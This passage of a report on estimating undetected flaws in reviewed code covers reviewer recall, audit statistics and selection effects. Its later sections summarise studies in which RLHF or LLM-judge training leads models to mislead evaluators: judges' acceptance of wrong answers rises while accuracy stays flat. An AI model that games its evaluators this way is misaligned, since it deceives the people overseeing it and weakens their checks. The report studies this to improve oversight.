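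Real critics have equally uneven recall. In Kumar, Bararia and Raj's test, Claude Haiku 4.5 found 29% of the flaws overall, but 70% of the security flaws, 25% of the logic errors and no performance problems. Yang and colleagues found that recall varied even among security flaws, with eight models catching an average of nearly three in four memory errors but only about half of the logic errors. All eight models missed 23 of the 265 vulnerabilities, most of them logic errors.

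Minor flaws can also distort an average, because there are so many of them. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) found that, in agents' bug-fixing pull requests, bugs were less frequent than other issues but disproportionately severe. If the worked example also included 300 minor flaws, such as badly named variables, and reviewers caught 80% of them, average coverage would rise from 62% to 75% even though reviewers found no more of the serious flaws.

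Average recall across all defects can also understate how well a critic catches the severe ones. Zheng and colleagues found that most models' recall was fairly steady for the more severe defects and dropped for trivial ones.

### Auditing a sample of accepted outputs

The best check on the estimate is to audit a random sample of accepted changes. Auditors should get much more time than reviewers, run the code, and look specifically for each kind of flaw.

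Often an audit will find nothing. If a share $p$ of accepted changes contain a flaw and auditors never miss one, the chance that $n$ audited changes are all clean is $(1-p)^n$. This falls to 5% when

$$p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

By the rule of three, if $n$ audited outputs contain no flaws, the flaw rate is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. A clean audit of 100 changes gives a limit of 3%, and one of 300 gives 1%. In the middle case above, with 46 flaws in 1,000 changes, an audit of 100 would have less than a 1% chance of coming back clean. If it did, that would mean the estimate is too high or the auditors are missing flaws.

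The rule works for any count of zero. In *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), people rechecked 25 apparent false alarms by an LLM judge and found no genuine ones, which puts the genuine share below about 12%.

Auditors also miss flaws, often the same ones reviewers miss, because they have similar training and read the same code. If auditors find a share $a$ of the flaws, the limit becomes $3/(an)$. Suppose they find every logic error but only one missing input check in five. A clean audit of 100 changes then gives an upper limit of 3% for logic errors and 15% for missing checks, or 150 in 1,000 changes. The middle case has only 20 missing checks before any review, so the team learns almost nothing about them from the audit.

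The coffee-ordering agent that Zhang and colleagues studied is an extreme example. People found 23 defects in 100 conversations that its gate had passed. Someone who treated the gate as a perfect auditor would have concluded that fewer than about 3% of those conversations had defects. Careful people miss defects too. The two people who independently checked 80 conversations disagreed about eight, and seven of those contained a real defect that one of them had missed.

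A team can measure $a$ by hiding changes with known flaws of each kind in the audit sample. For kinds that auditors rarely find by reading, the team needs another method, such as passing a negative number to every function that takes a number.

False alarms matter as well. METR's maintainers rejected 32% of the human-written changes they reviewed, although the projects had in fact merged all of them. If auditors flag a share $q$ of outputs, catch a share $a$ of the flawed ones and wrongly flag a share $f$ of the sound ones, the standard correction is

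$$\text{true share flawed} = \frac{q-f}{a-f}$$

If auditors flag 5% of changes, catch 60% of the flawed ones and wrongly flag 2% of the sound ones, the true share of flawed changes is about 5.2%. If they wrongly flag 5% of the sound ones instead, the formula gives zero. With a false alarm rate near 32%, the audit couldn't detect a flaw rate of a few per cent. An alleged flaw should therefore count only once someone has reproduced it, preferably with a failing test.

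### When verdicts decide which outputs survive

The estimate assumes that reviewers' verdicts don't affect which flaws the model produces or which outputs people use. This assumption fails when a team discards rejected outputs, picks the best-reviewed of several attempts, or trains a model on the verdicts.

Suppose 10 of 100 outputs have flaw A and 10 others have flaw B. Reviewers catch 80% of the A flaws and 20% of the B flaws, and the team throws away every output they reject.

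| | Before review | After rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 100 | 90 |
| With flaw A | 10 | 2 |
| With flaw B | 10 | 8 |
| Share with a flaw | 20% | 11% |
| Same reviewers' recall on these flaws | 50% | 32% |

The outputs have improved, but B's share of the flaws has risen from half to 80%. If the same reviewers checked the 90 again with the same skill, they would find only about a third of the flaws, because most of the ones they are good at finding are already gone.

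Selection can even make flaw B more common among the remaining outputs. If the reviewers also reject 30% of the 80 sound outputs, 66 outputs remain and 8 of them have flaw B. Its share rises from 10% to 12% because the reviewers were more likely to reject a sound output than one with flaw B.

Training on verdicts can go further than selection, because the model can learn to produce more of whatever reviewers accept.

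### Human evaluators after training from human feedback

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes wrong outputs harder for people to catch. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long text and argued for its choice; in the other, a model wrote programs. They trained the models with rewards that stood in for human approval, then asked people to judge outputs from before and after training without telling them which was which.

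For the questions, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per answer. For the programs, 10 students with Python experience had ten minutes and could run their own tests. The table gives the share of wrong outputs they accepted as correct.

| Task and reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward based on evaluations of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, reward based on general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
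| Programs, reward based on two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of wrong programs that people caught fell from 70% to 52%. The models' answers and programs were correct hardly more often than before. People spent slightly longer on the later programs, so lack of effort doesn't explain the drop. When the researchers instead rewarded models for actually being correct, the models were correct more often and people's acceptance of wrong outputs rose much less.

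Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, raise a serious objection to the question-answering results. From the published code, they found that training had cut the texts so short that 86–88% of the questions were unanswerable, so the trained model could hardly learn to answer correctly. The model that supplied the reward never saw the text, so its scores couldn't reflect whether an answer was correct.

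The repeat training covered one of the three setups, the one with general chatbot preferences. With the full text, a newer model and a prompt that asked for reasoning, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. With the same newer model and prompt but the text cut again, accuracy stayed near chance, though the reward no longer rose while accuracy fell. The original result therefore seems to depend on the older model or prompt as well as on the missing text. The human evaluations weren't repeated, so nobody knows whether people would find the corrected model's mistakes harder to catch.

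The programming task had a milder version of the problem, with about a third of the problem descriptions cut off. The critics say in *Is the evidence in Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans*, the version of their critique on the forum LessWrong, that they would be somewhat surprised if the missing text explained most of the effect on that task. In a reply on the same page, the original team argues that many companies also train on shortened texts, and that it withheld the text from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long source.

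The objection makes the question-answering figures a poor guide to well-run training. They are still relevant to a team whose reviewers can't see the sources, since that team would be rewarding answers it can't check. The programming result is stronger evidence, but it comes from ten students and only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.049).

If training cut both reviewers' recall on logic errors by the same proportion as in the programming task, the logic errors left in the worked example would rise from 22 to about 30.

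### Later tests with LLM judges

Later experiments replaced the human evaluators with LLM judges that had no reference answer. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained a model on its own judgments of its answers to school mathematics problems. The share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that was correct stayed near 20%. A panel of judges from three model families still accepted 55% of the wrong answers, even though all three had to agree to accept an answer.

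Zhou had deliberately kept accuracy low by suppressing the model's reasoning. When the model could reason and started at 84% accuracy, the gap between acceptance and accuracy was only about 9 percentage points. A model that is nearly always right has few wrong answers for a judge to accept, so the danger is greatest on tasks the model often fails. When the judge had to commit to its own answer before assessing the model's, it accepted 1% of the wrong answers instead of 72%. This remedy is easy to apply when each question has one short answer, but harder for a research report.

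In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two very small models against several judges. The judges' acceptance rate rose in all 11 pairings where Wang recorded it, but no pairing gained more than 4 percentage points in accuracy. Larger judges from the same family accepted fewer wrong answers. With the smaller model, the share of wrong answers accepted had risen by late in training from 45% to 99% for the 1.5-billion-parameter judge, from 27% to 86% for the 3-billion judge, and from 16% to 47% for the 7-billion judge.

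As a control, Wang rewarded both models for correct answers. The larger model gained about 5 points in accuracy, but the smaller model showed no clear gain, so the judges didn't necessarily cause the smaller model's lack of progress.

Some of a judge's mistakes spread further than others. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". When a judge wrongly accepted an answer, the model repeated it for that question, but little of the effect carried over to new questions. A judge's tendency to reject answers to a whole kind of question did carry over. One judge rejected 11 of the 12 correct training answers about capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. On questions that weren't in its training, the model trained with that judge then refused to name 98% of the former capitals it had known.

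Overall accuracy and the share of refusals didn't reveal the loss, and a majority vote of five judges caused much the same loss. The judge's errors were wrong rejections, so the experiment doesn't show that a kind of flaw the judge overlooks would spread the same way. It's still a reason to compare each kind of output separately before and after training.

A team that selects or trains on verdicts should not use its audit results for either purpose. Otherwise, it will also be optimizing for passing the audit, which will no longer be an independent check.

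### Signs that an estimate is out of date

An estimate can become outdated even if no one changes the review process. The table lists the main signs and what the team should do about each.

| Sign | What to redo |
|---|---|
| A new model writes the outputs | Frequencies, and both reviewers' recall |
| Outputs get longer or involve more files | Both reviewers' recall |
| A new critic, prompt or review tool | The critic's recall and the overlap |
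| Verdicts start to influence selection or training | Everything, on new outputs |
| An audit finds a kind of flaw that isn't in the estimate | The list of kinds |
| The audited flaw rate falls outside the estimated range | The guessed inputs first |

A new author model can change the mix of flaws even if the overall success rate stays the same. METR found that Claude Opus 4's changes were acceptable only slightly more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but that many of its failures now passed the tests and had poor code quality. Reviewers used to broken code would have had to look for different flaws.

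The evidence on whether longer code changes are harder to review is mixed. Kumar, Bararia and Raj report that Claude Haiku 4.5's F1 score dropped from 0.66 on changes under 10 lines to 0.04 on those over 150. But most of their short changes had inserted bugs, while the long ones came from real projects with an automatically built answer key, so length may explain only part of the drop. Yang and colleagues found at most a weak link between recall and the size of a change. The number of files involved in the flaw mattered much more. Models found about seven in ten vulnerabilities whose cause lay in one file, but fewer than four in ten when the cause was spread over five or more.

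Switching critics can also raise recall much more for some kinds of flaw than for others. GPT-6 sol improved on GPT-5.6 sol most for logic errors and integer overflows (numbers too large for the space reserved for them). Anthropic's Defending Code tool found all ten flaws that involved operations running at the same time, while no model without it found more than six. In the worked example, a new critic that found 80% of the logic errors would raise average coverage from 62% to 73%, but 12 missing input checks and 7 performance problems would still get through.
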